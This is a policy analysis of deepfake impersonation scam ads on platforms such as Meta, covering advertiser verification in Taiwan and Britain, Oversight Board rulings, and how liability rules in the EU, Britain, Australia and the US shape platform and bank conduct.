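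Copyright provides the best evidence of how often notices are wrong. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, studied a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's search engine. In about 4% of the requests, the material plainly didn't match the copyrighted work the sender named. Another 28% or so were questionable for other reasons. Most of these requests came from automated systems, so carelessness probably caused many more of the errors than malice did.

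Automatic matching can also make mistakes on a large scale. Content ID, YouTube's copyright matching system, made over 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, according to the company. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of these and won about 60% of the disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims were wrong or not worth defending. That is 0.3% of the total, but many uploaders with a good case may never have disputed the claim. Most of these claims diverted the video's advertising income instead of removing the video, so they did less harm than takedowns would have.

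The Take It Down Act has no equivalent of the counter-notice in American copyright law. This omission is easier to defend for intimate images than it would be for political videos or small businesses' ads, because wrongly removing an intimate image usually does much less harm than leaving up one that should be removed. If 1% of Meta's 159 million ad removals in 2025 were mistakes, it took down about 1.6 million legitimate ads.

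### The Oversight Board's deepfake cases

In other cases, a platform makes the opposite mistake and leaves a fake up because nobody looks at the complaint. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a video that falsely showed a Scottish Labour councillor saying that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". The councillor and another person both reported the video and then appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed it at either stage, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*. The other person then appealed to the board, whose decisions bind Meta.

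On 17 September 2026 the board ordered Meta to remove the video, about ten months after it went up. The video and the album it was in had received more than 5,000 views. A majority of the board ruled that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of rape. A minority disagreed because they thought it targeted the councillor's supposed views.

The majority did not think the deception alone justified removal and wanted a "High Risk AI" label instead. So if the words falsely attributed to the councillor had been less hateful, the board might have let the video stay up with a label. Meta had decided against any label, partly because the video seemed intended to be funny, according to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026).

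The same day, the board ordered Meta to remove an altered news interview with a young Muslim woman who had campaigned on women's health. The video made her appear to announce a new official health role and give fitness advice while eating junk food. AI-made pictures and videos mocking her had received tens of millions of views across the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026).

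Meta's rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" protected neither woman. It doesn't cover adult public figures, such as the councillor. It covers private adults, but not when a fake merely misrepresents what they did, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). Faster review would not have helped in either case, because Meta's reviewers thought the videos were allowed.

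An earlier case, decided by the board in June 2026, shows that fast detection can also be useless. Meta's software flagged a sexualised AI video on Instagram the day after a user posted it, but the company didn't prioritise it for human review. Two users then reported it, and one said it impersonated a friend. Meta later said it had no indication that the woman was real because she hadn't reported the video herself, but she had already closed her account. The board recommended letting people name trusted friends or relatives who can report such images for them, which could get a valid report to Meta sooner.

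*Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the September cases, the board called the rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made nine recommendations, giving Meta 60 days to respond. The recommendations included showing high-risk AI content to fewer people and putting a warning screen in front of AI-made content. The board also wanted heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content. Those penalties could raise F, but only if a banned user can't open another account for a few cents.

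## Does verifying advertisers reduce impersonation?

At the end of 2025, little stopped a banned advertiser from returning to Facebook or Instagram with a new account. Interaksyon reported that a customer needed only an ordinary user account to buy most ads, and that opening one took an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that Meta might never check. Advertiser verification checks an advertiser's identity before its ads may run. If it works, a banned impersonator needs a new identity as well as a new account.

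### What a platform can check

An identity document, such as a passport, shows who is opening the account. A company registration shows that a business legally exists. Payment details can show who is paying for the ads. The payer may be neither the account holder nor the business in the ad. A licence check shows whether the advertiser may legally sell a regulated product, such as an investment.

None of these checks shows whether the person in an ad agreed to appear in it. If Gala bought the ad with Emily Schuman's face, it could have proved its identity to Meta and run the ad unchanged. Verification would still have helped Schuman if Meta had told her who paid for the ad, because she could then have complained to the buyer or sued.

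*Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 3* (2026), from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, proposes a check aimed more directly at impersonation. The platform would confirm that the account holder works for, or on behalf of, the person or organisation they are advertising. It could do this by sending a one-time code to an email address at the company's domain, for example. Someone posing as a bank would fail unless they could read the bank's email. Ofcom expects this to work best against accounts that pretend to belong to somebody else. It would do less about a real company that uses someone's face in its ad without permission.

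### How a check raises the restart cost

Suppose a platform asks for an identity document, and an impersonator can get a usable one for $200 (an invented price). If the platform never accepts that identity again after a ban, the restart cost, F, rises from $31 to $231. At a margin of $50 an hour, the break-even lifetime rises from 37 minutes to 4.6 hours. But if the impersonator can open a new account with the same document, the $200 is a one-off expense and F stays at $31.

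The platform therefore has to keep a record of everyone it has banned and compare new advertisers with it. It also has to ban people quickly. If it waits for eight offences, as Meta did with small advertisers, an impersonator can spread the cost of one identity over eight ads:

| Rules on the platform | Restart cost per ad | Break-even lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| No identity check, ban at first offence | $31 | 37 minutes |
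| No identity check, ban at eighth offence | $4.75 | 6 minutes |
| Identity check, but a banned identity works again | $31 | 37 minutes |
| Identity check, new identity needed, ban at first offence | $231 | 4.6 hours |
| Identity check, new identity needed, ban at eighth offence | $29.75 | 36 minutes |

At these prices, a platform that verifies every advertiser but bans them only at the eighth offence does no better than one that verifies none and bans them at the first.

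### Taiwan's rules

According to Interaksyon, Taiwan passed a law in 2023, after investment scam ads rose sharply, requiring social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. (Ofcom dates the rules to the Fraud Crime Prevention Act of 2024.) Regulators told Meta privately that it also had to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but the regulators were unhappy with its progress. In 2024 they extended the verification requirement to all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran.

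Meta's staff had calculated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. Fines of $180,000 each on 1,900 ads would have cancelled out that income. The staff concluded that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

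The fines Taiwan has imposed are much smaller. In 2025 it fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations. In August 2026 it imposed two more fines of NT$5 million each (roughly $160,000) on a single day, as SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成* reports. One concerned the disclosure of AI-made or deepfake likenesses in ads, and the other concerned Meta's handling of scam ads. Neither fine was for failing to verify an advertiser. Meta responded that it had dealt with more than 99% of cases within the time limit.

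Opposition legislators think this is far too lenient. On 24 September 2026 they complained that fines averaged only NT$31,000 per case and called for use of the NT$100 million maximum, according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. They must be counting cases differently from the August decisions, since each of those fines was about 160 times their average. The threat worked because the penalty would have grown with every ad, whereas even the August fines are trivial next to $342 million a year.

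### Was the fall 29% or 96%?

In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and identity impersonation by 94% over about a year.

Both sets of figures could be right. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification on scam ads in general, while the ministry reported the combined result of all Taiwan's measures for two kinds of scam. Besides requiring verification, Taiwan had built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a portal where citizens could report fraud, and partnered with companies to detect scams.

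If the two figures measured the same ads, verification would have left 71 of every 100 impersonations, and the other steps would have had to remove 65 of those 71. That is possible, but the ministry did not publish its definitions or its baseline. Ofcom warns that the 96% may partly reflect changes in how people detect or report scam ads, or in how visible the ads are. A comparison with an unusually bad month would also exaggerate the fall.

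The 29% figure is the better estimate of what verification does by itself, at least at first. Meta's staff wrote it for internal use, so they had less reason to make it look good or bad for regulators. The long-run effect could be larger, because impersonators use up identities as the platform bans them, or smaller, because they learn how to pass the check.

Another internal analysis found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If this compares totals, a third of the problematic advertising came from advertisers who had identified themselves, and a platform has to catch those advertisers in some other way.

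Scammers are still trying to advertise in Taiwan. Between January and mid-July 2026, Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam ads there and disabled over 40,000 ad accounts, according to the Taiwanese news report *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* (蘇, 2026). That is about 78 ads per account, if those accounts placed all of them. At that rate, even a $200 identity adds less than $3 to the cost of each ad. But the total may include many ads that Meta blocked before anyone saw them, so we can't tell from it how many scams reached people.

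There is less evidence from Singapore, where neither Meta nor the government seems to have published a separate figure for the effect of verification. At the end of 2025, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs told Reuters that scammers still used Meta's products more than any others. The ministry had asked Meta for a formal explanation and planned to broaden the verification rules, including by requiring facial recognition to prevent impersonation of public figures. That requirement would also cover the face in the ad, which a check of the buyer's identity misses.

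### Checking licences

Licence checks may reduce scams more than identity checks do. In 2021, Google began requiring financial ads in Britain to be placed or approved by a firm authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator. According to Ofcom, the FCA reported that financial scam ads on Google initially fell by nearly 100%.

An impersonator can buy or borrow an identity far more easily than a financial licence. Impersonators usually get around a licence check by posing as a licensed firm, quoting its reference number and linking to a copy of its website. Ofcom suggests that platforms compare the advertiser's details with the FCA's register and then send a code to an email address at the domain listed there. That should stop anyone who has copied a firm's public details but can't read its email.

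However, the platform first has to recognise that an ad is financial. A Reuters reporter submitted an invented high-return investment ad to Facebook without declaring it as a financial ad. Meta approved it in Britain without further checks, but blocked it in Australia and asked for proof of authorisation. This was only one ad, but the Australian block shows that Meta had software that could recognise it as financial. Ads like the ones that impersonated Martin Wolf are probably harder to classify, since an invitation to join a WhatsApp group needn't mention a financial product.

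### Where the blocked ads went

Advertisers on Meta can target several countries with one campaign. Suppose a scammer spends $900 a day, split equally between Taiwan, Japan and Malaysia. If Meta blocks the ads in Taiwan because the scammer hasn't been verified, its software can shift Taiwan's $300 to Japan and Malaysia. The scammer keeps the account and most of the income, and Meta still gets the $900.

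Meta's staff found this kind of displacement in their experiments. "Revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", they wrote in March 2025, and they expected the harm to move too. A 29% fall in Taiwan therefore doesn't mean that the affected scammers took 29% less from people worldwide.

Interaksyon reports no figure for how much of the harm moved, but probably not all of it did. An ad in Chinese with a Taiwanese celebrity would persuade few people in Brazil, though a deepfake of a world-famous investor could work almost anywhere. The scammer might also have to pay more to reach additional people in the remaining countries, or those people might be harder to fool.

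A national rule can therefore protect people at home while doing little to make impersonation unprofitable, especially if the country is small. Some of the scams it keeps out also move to other countries. Meta's staff concluded that unless verification was "enforced globally", the company would mostly be relocating scams. In briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg, they warned that regulators in the countries receiving the displaced ads might then crack down too. Reuters couldn't establish whether he saw the notes.

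Displacement is avoidable because Meta decides what happens to an ad it can't show in Taiwan. It could refuse to move the ad elsewhere until the advertiser passes a check. This would delay an honest exporter that had skipped the Taiwanese paperwork, but a scammer would no longer get the same exposure by default.

When a rule covers a larger market, scam advertisers have fewer places to move their ads. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission's investigation found "millions of these deceptive advertisements" on Facebook and Instagram, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026). The Commission told Meta to overhaul its handling of scam ads or risk a heavy fine, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*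 (2026). If the overhaul included advertiser verification, it would cover all 27 EU countries.

### What verification would cost Meta

In 2024, Meta asked a company that verifies advertisers for Google what the same service would cost. The company quoted at least $20 per advertiser, which Meta considered too expensive, according to an internal document. A Meta spokesman instead said the vendor's process took too long.

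Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion to implement. Blocking advertisers that remained unverified could cost it even more, up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 figures. Meta's managers also worried about losing sales of a paid verification badge for businesses, which costs up to $349.99 a month.

In 2024, 45% of Meta's advertising revenue came from unverified sources. A loss of 4.8% would be about a ninth of that, so Meta must have expected most of these advertisers to pass the check, or others to buy the ad space. Some honest advertisers would also fail the check or not bother with it, so the 4.8% doesn't show how much of the lost income would have come from scams.

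Meta could introduce verification in any country within six weeks, according to the documents. It chose to wait until a law required it, a policy staff called "reactive only". In Hong Kong, Meta's staff helped regulators write a voluntary anti-scam charter, and a lobbyist then reported that Hong Kong had relaxed rules that would have forced verification of financial advertisers. The regulators told Reuters they had no authority to impose such a requirement. Meta denies trying to stall or weaken regulation and calls verification "not a silver bullet".

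Meta considered verifying all advertisers without being required to. Staff argued in November 2024 that this would let the company set its own timetable and definition of verification. They planned to announce it in the first half of 2025, but Meta's leaders postponed the announcement and then cancelled it.

### Google's 90% and Meta's 90%

Google announced in 2020 that it would verify all its advertisers, and reported in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta has since set a target based on revenue rather than the number of advertisers. It wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%.

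These percentages measure different things. If a platform has 1,000 advertisers and the 100 largest bring in 90% of its revenue, verifying only those 100 would cover 90% of revenue but just 10% of advertisers.

Meta's target is the weaker protection against impersonators who use many small, new accounts. In 2022, Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products. The unverified 10% of revenue would have been about $20 billion in 2025, more than the roughly $16 billion Meta expected to earn from all prohibited ads in 2024, so Meta could in principle reach its target without verifying any scammers.

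Meta says this won't happen because it will verify the highest-risk categories, leaving only low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop" unverified. For that to work, Meta has to tell a new ice cream shop from a scammer who claims to run one. It can use the ad, the website it links to and the account's behaviour, but it already uses software to look for scams and misses many of them.

The latest figure is from 19 November 2026, when Sezen Yeşil, Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, announced that 50% of "our advertisers" were verified. It is unclear whether she meant advertisers in Türkiye or worldwide. The headline of Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) gives the goal as verifying 90% of advertisers, which would be a stricter target than 90% of revenue. With less than a month of 2026 left, Meta doesn't seem to have published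 a revenue figure more recent than the 70%.

Even verifying most advertisers doesn't end impersonation attempts. Ofcom notes that Google suspended 39.2 million advertiser accounts in 2024, most of them before they had shown an ad. This suggests that opening an advertiser account is still easy enough that people keep trying, even if few succeed.

### What platforms ask for

The Check My Ads Institute, an American group that campaigns against advertising fraud, opened accounts on several ad platforms to see what they would ask for. Its *Advertiser Verification Across Platforms* (June 2026) concludes that there is no common standard. The only thing every platform asked for was a business address or location. Only three (TikTok, Google and Microsoft) asked for proof of identity. TikTok accepted a certificate of registration, a business licence or articles of association, while Microsoft also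 asked for a tax number and could request proof that the company owned its website.

Google asked the most questions, including who paid for the ads, who made them, who else could sign in to the account and whom customers would hold responsible if the goods never arrived. It also selected the group for a second round of checks more than six months after the group's first campaign. But Google warned that it would publish the answer about who paid without verifying it. A fraudster could therefore name anyone, though an honest agency would presumably name its client.

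X asked for a business email address, and later for a website, a payment method and a billing address. It then held the campaign until the account was "verified", which required only a premium subscription at $10 a month. X verified the account within a second of the purchase. In the running example, another $10 would raise F from $31 to $41 and extend the break-even lifetime from 37 to 49 minutes. This verification adds a small fee without checking the advertiser's identity, and the badge may make an impersonator more convincing.

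Check My Ads also tried Thrad, which sells ads in AI chatbots' answers. Thrad's website marked the account as verified without proof of identity, though the campaign never ran.

The investigation recorded what platforms asked of one genuine organisation. It did not test how well they would have caught a fraudster, and a platform might ask for more if an account looked suspicious. Check My Ads also has an interest in the findings, since it wants the law to require these checks. Even so, these caveats do not easily account for the experience with X.

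### Ways around the check

Someone who can't pass a check can rent an account from someone who has passed it. A shop that depends on its ads wouldn't risk a permanent ban for a few hundred dollars, but a person who never plans to advertise has little to lose by lending their name. F therefore depends on the price of the cheapest identity the platform will accept. The $200 in the example could easily be too high, since accounts ready to place ads cost no more than about €15 in late 2025. Sellers may charge more, though, for accounts that have passed a strict check. Regulators could track the price of verified accounts to test how well verification is working.

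Fraudsters can also hijack an honest advertiser's account. Ofcom expects that stricter checks on new accounts may encourage this, so it proposes stronger login security and a quick way for owners to report a takeover.

Resellers are a problem because a platform may know the agency but not its clients. Meta's large Chinese agencies rented accounts to smaller ones, so an identity check on the agency would have revealed little about who made an ad. Ofcom suggests that the platform ask at least one client to vouch for an agency. A dishonest agency could pass with one real client and then run scams for others, so Ofcom wants another check if, for example, an agency suddenly starts advertising a much better-known brand.

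Forged documents work best when the platform checks only a picture of them. Checking the details with the issuing authority would catch an invented identity, but not a stolen one. Platforms can compare names, phone numbers and payment cards with databases of stolen details, though these cover only thefts that someone has reported.

A shell company, which exists on paper but does no real business, doesn't need to forge its registration. Ofcom points out that registering a company is much easier in some countries than in others. If a platform bans the company, its owner can register another, so the ban has to cover the people and payment methods behind the company. Check My Ads wants platforms to identify the beneficial owners of every business they deal with, meaning the people who ultimately control it.

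### Small and anonymous advertisers

If advertisers had to pay for verification, a $20 check would add 40% to the cost of a $50 campaign but only 0.04% to that of a $50,000 one. Small businesses may also lack the right documents. Ofcom notes that a sole trader doesn't appear in the register of companies and may not have a business email address. It expects an appeals process to help, but a trader advertising a weekend market can't wait weeks for an appeal.

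Other advertisers, such as a refuge for abused women, a critic of a violent government or someone who sells crafts from home, have reasons to hide their names from the public. Regulators often want users to see part of an advertiser's identity, as they can with American political ads on Facebook. But the platform can check a passport and show users only the advertiser's country. This hides the advertiser's name from the public, but doesn't protect it from a data breach or a government that demands the records.

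Platforms can also let unverified advertisers run ads but limit their spending. Ofcom's proposals for risky accounts include limits on spending and on the number of people who see an ad. Suppose a scammer spends $30 an hour on ads and takes $80 an hour from victims. If the platform limits a new account to $30 of ads a day, the scammer makes $50 a day instead of $50 an hour. With F at $31, the break-even lifetime rises from 37 minutes to about 15 hours. The market trader could still advertise without an identity check. The scammer could open more accounts, but each would have to survive for about 15 hours to repay its own cost.

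### Ofcom's draft code

Ofcom published its draft code for paid ads on the largest social networks and search engines on 10 July 2026, under Britain's Online Safety Act. Before a new account's ads could reach British users, a platform would have to check that the account holder represents the person or organisation they are advertising, compare the account with those it has banned, and look for signs of fraud. The platform would restrict risky accounts and repeat the checks when something important changed, such as the account's name. Financial advertisers would also need a licence check. Platforms could choose their own methods and would not have to require identity documents. They could also depart from the code if they showed that they were meeting their legal duties in another way.

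Ofcom estimates that the account checks would cost a platform starting from nothing £109,000 to £313,000 at first and £48,000 to £108,000 a year after that. That is far less than Meta's $2 billion, partly because Ofcom priced a much simpler check. It assumed a platform would send codes to 400,000 new advertisers a year at four or five pence each, or £16,000 to £20,000 in total. Checking the same advertisers at $20 each would cost $8 million. Ofcom also left out the cost of looking for signs of fraud, which it couldn't estimate.

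Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 1* (2026) estimates that the whole code, which also covers matters such as reporting and the testing of AI tools that make ads, would cost each platform £15 million to £45 million over ten years. Ofcom estimates that fraudulent ads could cost Britain more than £800 million a year. If the code reduced people's exposure to these ads by 10% to 30%, the benefit over ten years would be £600 million to £2 billion. A benefit of £600 million would cover the highest estimated cost, £45 million each, for 13 platforms.

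The weak point is the 10% to 30% reduction, which Ofcom assumed as an illustration. If the reduction were only 1%, the benefit would be about £60 million, enough to cover the highest cost for only one platform. Ofcom also excludes the revenue that platforms would lose from fraudulent ads. That is reasonable when weighing costs and benefits for society, because the money ultimately comes from victims, but platforms have more reason to resist this cost than any other.

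The consultation closed on 2 October 2026, and Ofcom plans to publish its decision by mid-2027. It is consulting separately on software to detect fraudulent and financial ads. Without that software, Ofcom expects the licence check to miss advertisers who lie about what they are selling.

The Online Safety Act protects users in Britain, so the code would only require platforms to stop banned advertisers from reaching people there. A platform could comply and still show the same ads in other countries, as Meta did with the ads it blocked in Taiwan.

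## Does making platforms or banks pay for losses change their conduct?

Meta's staff expected advertiser verification to reduce scams, but Meta would have paid for it while users got most of the benefit. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm or to pay a penalty for failing to prevent it, can give a company a stronger financial reason to prevent scams.

### Who can prevent a loss most cheaply?

The usual economic argument comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should pay for it. That party then prevents the accident if prevention costs less than the harm, and otherwise pays for the harm.

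Suppose 1,000 advertisers join a platform, and ten of them are scammers who will each take $5,000 from victims. Checking every advertiser costs $5 each and stops six of the scammers, so the platform could prevent $30,000 of losses for $5,000. If victims bear the losses, checking costs the platform that $5,000 plus the six scammers' ad spending, and saves it nothing. If the platform has to pay for the losses, checking saves it $25,000, minus that ad spending.

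Users could also prevent the losses, but thousands of them would have to investigate every ad they saw. A victim's bank can question an unusual payment, though it rarely knows that a deepfake prompted it. The bank that receives the money may notice that a student's account has suddenly started taking in large sums from strangers. Who can prevent the loss most easily therefore depends on the fraud, and an ad platform can do nothing about a phone call in a cloned voice. For scam ads, the platform is a strong candidate because it sees the advertiser, the payment method and any earlier complaints before the first victim sees the ad.

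### Three kinds of liability

If a scam ad costs its victims $80 an hour, somebody reports it after 24 hours, and the platform removes it two hours later, the victims lose $2,080.

| Design | What the platform owes for this ad | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2,080 | Anything that reduces losses |
| Liability after notice | Nothing, if two hours counts as prompt | Acting on reports |
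| Fines for weak systems | Nothing for this ad, but perhaps a fine for poor checks in general | Whatever the regulator inspects |

Under strict liability, a platform pays for losses however careful it was. If new software could find the ad after one hour, the platform's bill would fall by $2,000. A platform liable only after notice has no reason to buy that software, because it already owes nothing. It might prefer not to look for such ads, in case a warning from its own software counted as notice. It would also benefit from a report form that was hard to find.

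Strict liability is hard to apply because somebody has to connect each loss to a platform. A victim may see an ad on Instagram, talk to the scammer on Telegram and send the money a month later. A regulator that fines platforms for weak checks doesn't have to trace losses, only to judge whether the checks were adequate. But a platform may then spend money on impressive paperwork instead of better checks, and it may never be fined. If it gains $10 million by neglecting its checks and expects a one-in-five chance of being caught, only a fine above $50 million would deter it.

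### What liability would cost Meta

According to Meta's internal documents, the company took in about $7 billion a year from high-risk scam ads and expected penalties of up to $1 billion. A single $1 billion penalty would equal about 52 days of that income.

This comparison makes the penalties look weaker than they are, because other advertisers would buy most of the space if Meta removed the ads. If Meta lost only a tenth of the income, as in the shoe shop example, removal would cost it $700 million a year. That would be worthwhile if it avoided a $1 billion penalty every year, but not if it avoided only a single $1 billion penalty for several years of ads. If Meta lost more than a seventh of the income, removal would cost more than even the annual penalty.

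Paying for victims' losses would be far more expensive. An internal Meta analysis found that regulation making the company liable for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, according to the Reuters account republished by Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine. In 2025, Meta gave its handling of scams the highest possible risk score in an internal ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks.

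The cost of verifying every advertiser is not directly comparable with the $9.3 billion liability. Verification could cost up to $9.9 billion in the first year, including $7.9 billion in lost revenue, but that figure is worldwide, while the liability figure covers only Europe and Britain. The two figures may also cover different periods, since Reuters does not say whether the $9.3 billion is an annual cost.

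If Europe and Britain accounted for a quarter of the verification costs, Meta would pay $500 million to set up verification there and lose up to $2 billion a year in revenue. Verification would remove only part of the $9.3 billion liability. In Taiwan and Singapore, it immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%, and a 29% cut in the liability would save Meta $2.7 billion. If the $9.3 billion is annual, verification could just about pay for itself in the first year and leave Meta about $700 million a year better off afterwards. If the $9.3 billion covers three years, verification would reduce the liability by only $900 million a year, which is less than it would cost.

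All these inputs are upper estimates, so the result could easily go either way. Still, liability on this scale would make Meta consider verification for commercial reasons, along with cheaper measures such as banning advertisers before their eighth offence. Meta's response to Taiwan's threatened fines also suggests large enough penalties change conduct.

### The EU's new payment rules

The EU is about to make banks pay for some impersonation scams and let them recover the money from platforms in certain cases. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced agreement on the law, the Payment Services Regulation. Governments approved the text by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December 2026, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their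 Money Back*, 2026). The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so it could not affect anyone before about autumn 2028.

Under Article 59, a bank must refund a customer if a fraudster tricked them by posing as that bank and seeming to use one of its own channels, such as its phone number or email address. The customer must report the fraud to the bank and the police. Within 15 business days, the bank must pay or explain its refusal, and it can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

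Large platforms and search engines can then owe the bank money if the fraud came from content that they had been told about and failed to remove, according to Vixio's *Revised EU Payments Regulation Package Moves Closer With Release of Draft Texts*. Suppose a fake bank page on Facebook leads to a €5,000 loss, which the bank refunds. The bank could claim the money from Meta if somebody had reported the page to Meta a week earlier and Meta had left it up, but it would bear the loss itself if nobody had reported the page.

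A report can give a bank a claim against the platform for a later loss, so banks have a reason to search for fakes of themselves and report them. This liability also makes it expensive for platforms to ignore reports. If users' reports count as notices, it would be costly to neglect 96% of the valid ones, as Meta's staff estimated the company did in 2023.

The rule does much less about ads like those that impersonated Martin Wolf. Article 59 does not cover a payment to a fake investment adviser, so the victim's bank would usually have no refund to reclaim from the platform. According to Vixio's summary, however, banks without proper fraud prevention must cover their customers' losses. A bank that did so could presumably pursue a platform that had ignored a notice about the ad. But if the bank's systems were adequate, the victim would normally bear the loss, even if Meta had received many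 reports about the ad.

### Fines under the Digital Services Act

The EU can already fine platforms for weak systems under the Digital Services Act. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission finds that Meta did not properly assess familiar tactics, such as AI-made ads in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. It also thinks Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures against fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting such ads. By the Commission's account, the risk stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual assessments.

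The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind the ads it runs, for instance through advertiser verification, and to exchange warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Meta can still contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. That would exceed even the $9.3 billion liability estimate. But the Commission can impose less, and it has fined other companies far less, including €200 million for the shopping platform Temu over illegal products. A fine of that size would equal about 12 days of Meta's worldwide income from high-risk scam ads.

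The Commission also took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding after opening the case in April 2024. If Meta earned $7 billion a year from high-risk scam ads throughout that time, and a quarter of it came from the EU, it earned about $4.5 billion there.

Even a modest fine can lead to changes, because the European Commission can demand them and impose further penalties if a company refuses. After its fine, Temu submitted an action plan, which the Commission accepted in October 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU accepts Temu plan on illegal products following €200m fine*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the plan will reduce the number of illegal products on sale.

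### Britain's bank refunds

Britain has gone furthest in making banks pay. Since 7 October 2024, banks there have had to refund most customers tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim and normally within five business days. The rule covers investment scams as well as fake bank calls. The customer's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. A bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

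This is close to strict liability, since a bank can't avoid liability by showing that it gave the right warnings. Splitting the cost also gives the receiving bank, which often paid nothing before, a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use.

Refunds have increased. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that in the rule's first nine months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in cases it covered. In 2023, when most large banks followed a voluntary code, victims of this type of fraud got back 67%. The two figures cover somewhat different cases, but the rise is probably too large for that to be the only reason.

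It is less clear whether banks now prevent more fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 20% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but the refund rule was in force for less than three months of that year. The first half of 2025 is a better test because the rule covered all of it and none of the first half of 2024. Cases fell by 8% between the two periods, while losses rose by 12% to £257.5 million. Banks may have stopped many small frauds, or fraudsters may have concentrated on people with more to lose. It's hard to tell how much of either change the rule caused without a comparable country that had no such rule.

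About two thirds of the cases began online, but those platforms pay nothing towards the refunds. Britain's rule may therefore have changed how banks handle suspicious payments, but it gives Meta no direct reason to reject an ad. Meta's main legal risk in Britain comes from the Online Safety Act, under which Ofcom has drafted its code on fraudulent ads.

### Australia's shared duties

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, requires companies in the industries it covers to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The government chose banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms as the first industries. The maximum penalty for the most serious breaches is about A$52.7 million, three times what the company gained from the breach, or 30% of its turnover during the breach, whichever is largest.

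A penalty of three times the gain deters a company only if the company thinks its chance of paying is more than one in three. For a small breach, the A$52.7 million penalty is the bigger threat.

Victims get no automatic refund. They first complain to the companies involved, and can then take the dispute to an independent complaints body. A company owes compensation only if it failed in its duties, so one that took reasonable steps owes nothing, however much the victim lost. If several companies failed, they can split the compensation. For example, someone who lost A$10,000 through a Facebook ad might recover part of it from Meta for accepting the ad and part from a bank for ignoring an obviously suspicious payment.

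This is closer to Calabresi's idea than the British rule is, because it can make the platform pay when the platform was best placed to act. But victims have to wait while the companies argue about who failed. Who pays also depends heavily on what counts as reasonable, which the framework leaves largely to detailed codes for each industry.

There seems to be no evidence yet of how the framework has affected losses. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by 26% in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, but that was before Parliament passed the law. The prospect of liability and the National Anti-Scam Centre, which the government set up in 2023 to share information between companies, may both have encouraged companies to act early.

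### Section 230 and advertising tools

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocks many claims against platforms. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a scammer writes an ad and Facebook only displays it, a victim can sue the scammer but usually not Facebook.

Section 230 does not protect a platform from liability for content it helped to create, since the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for developing content as one of its providers. It also doesn't always block claims that a platform broke its own promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), two Facebook users who had lost money to deceptive ads argued that Meta had promised in its terms of service to act against such ads. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred their other claims, including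 negligence, but let them pursue their claim for breach of contract, a kind of claim that a platform could avoid by promising less.

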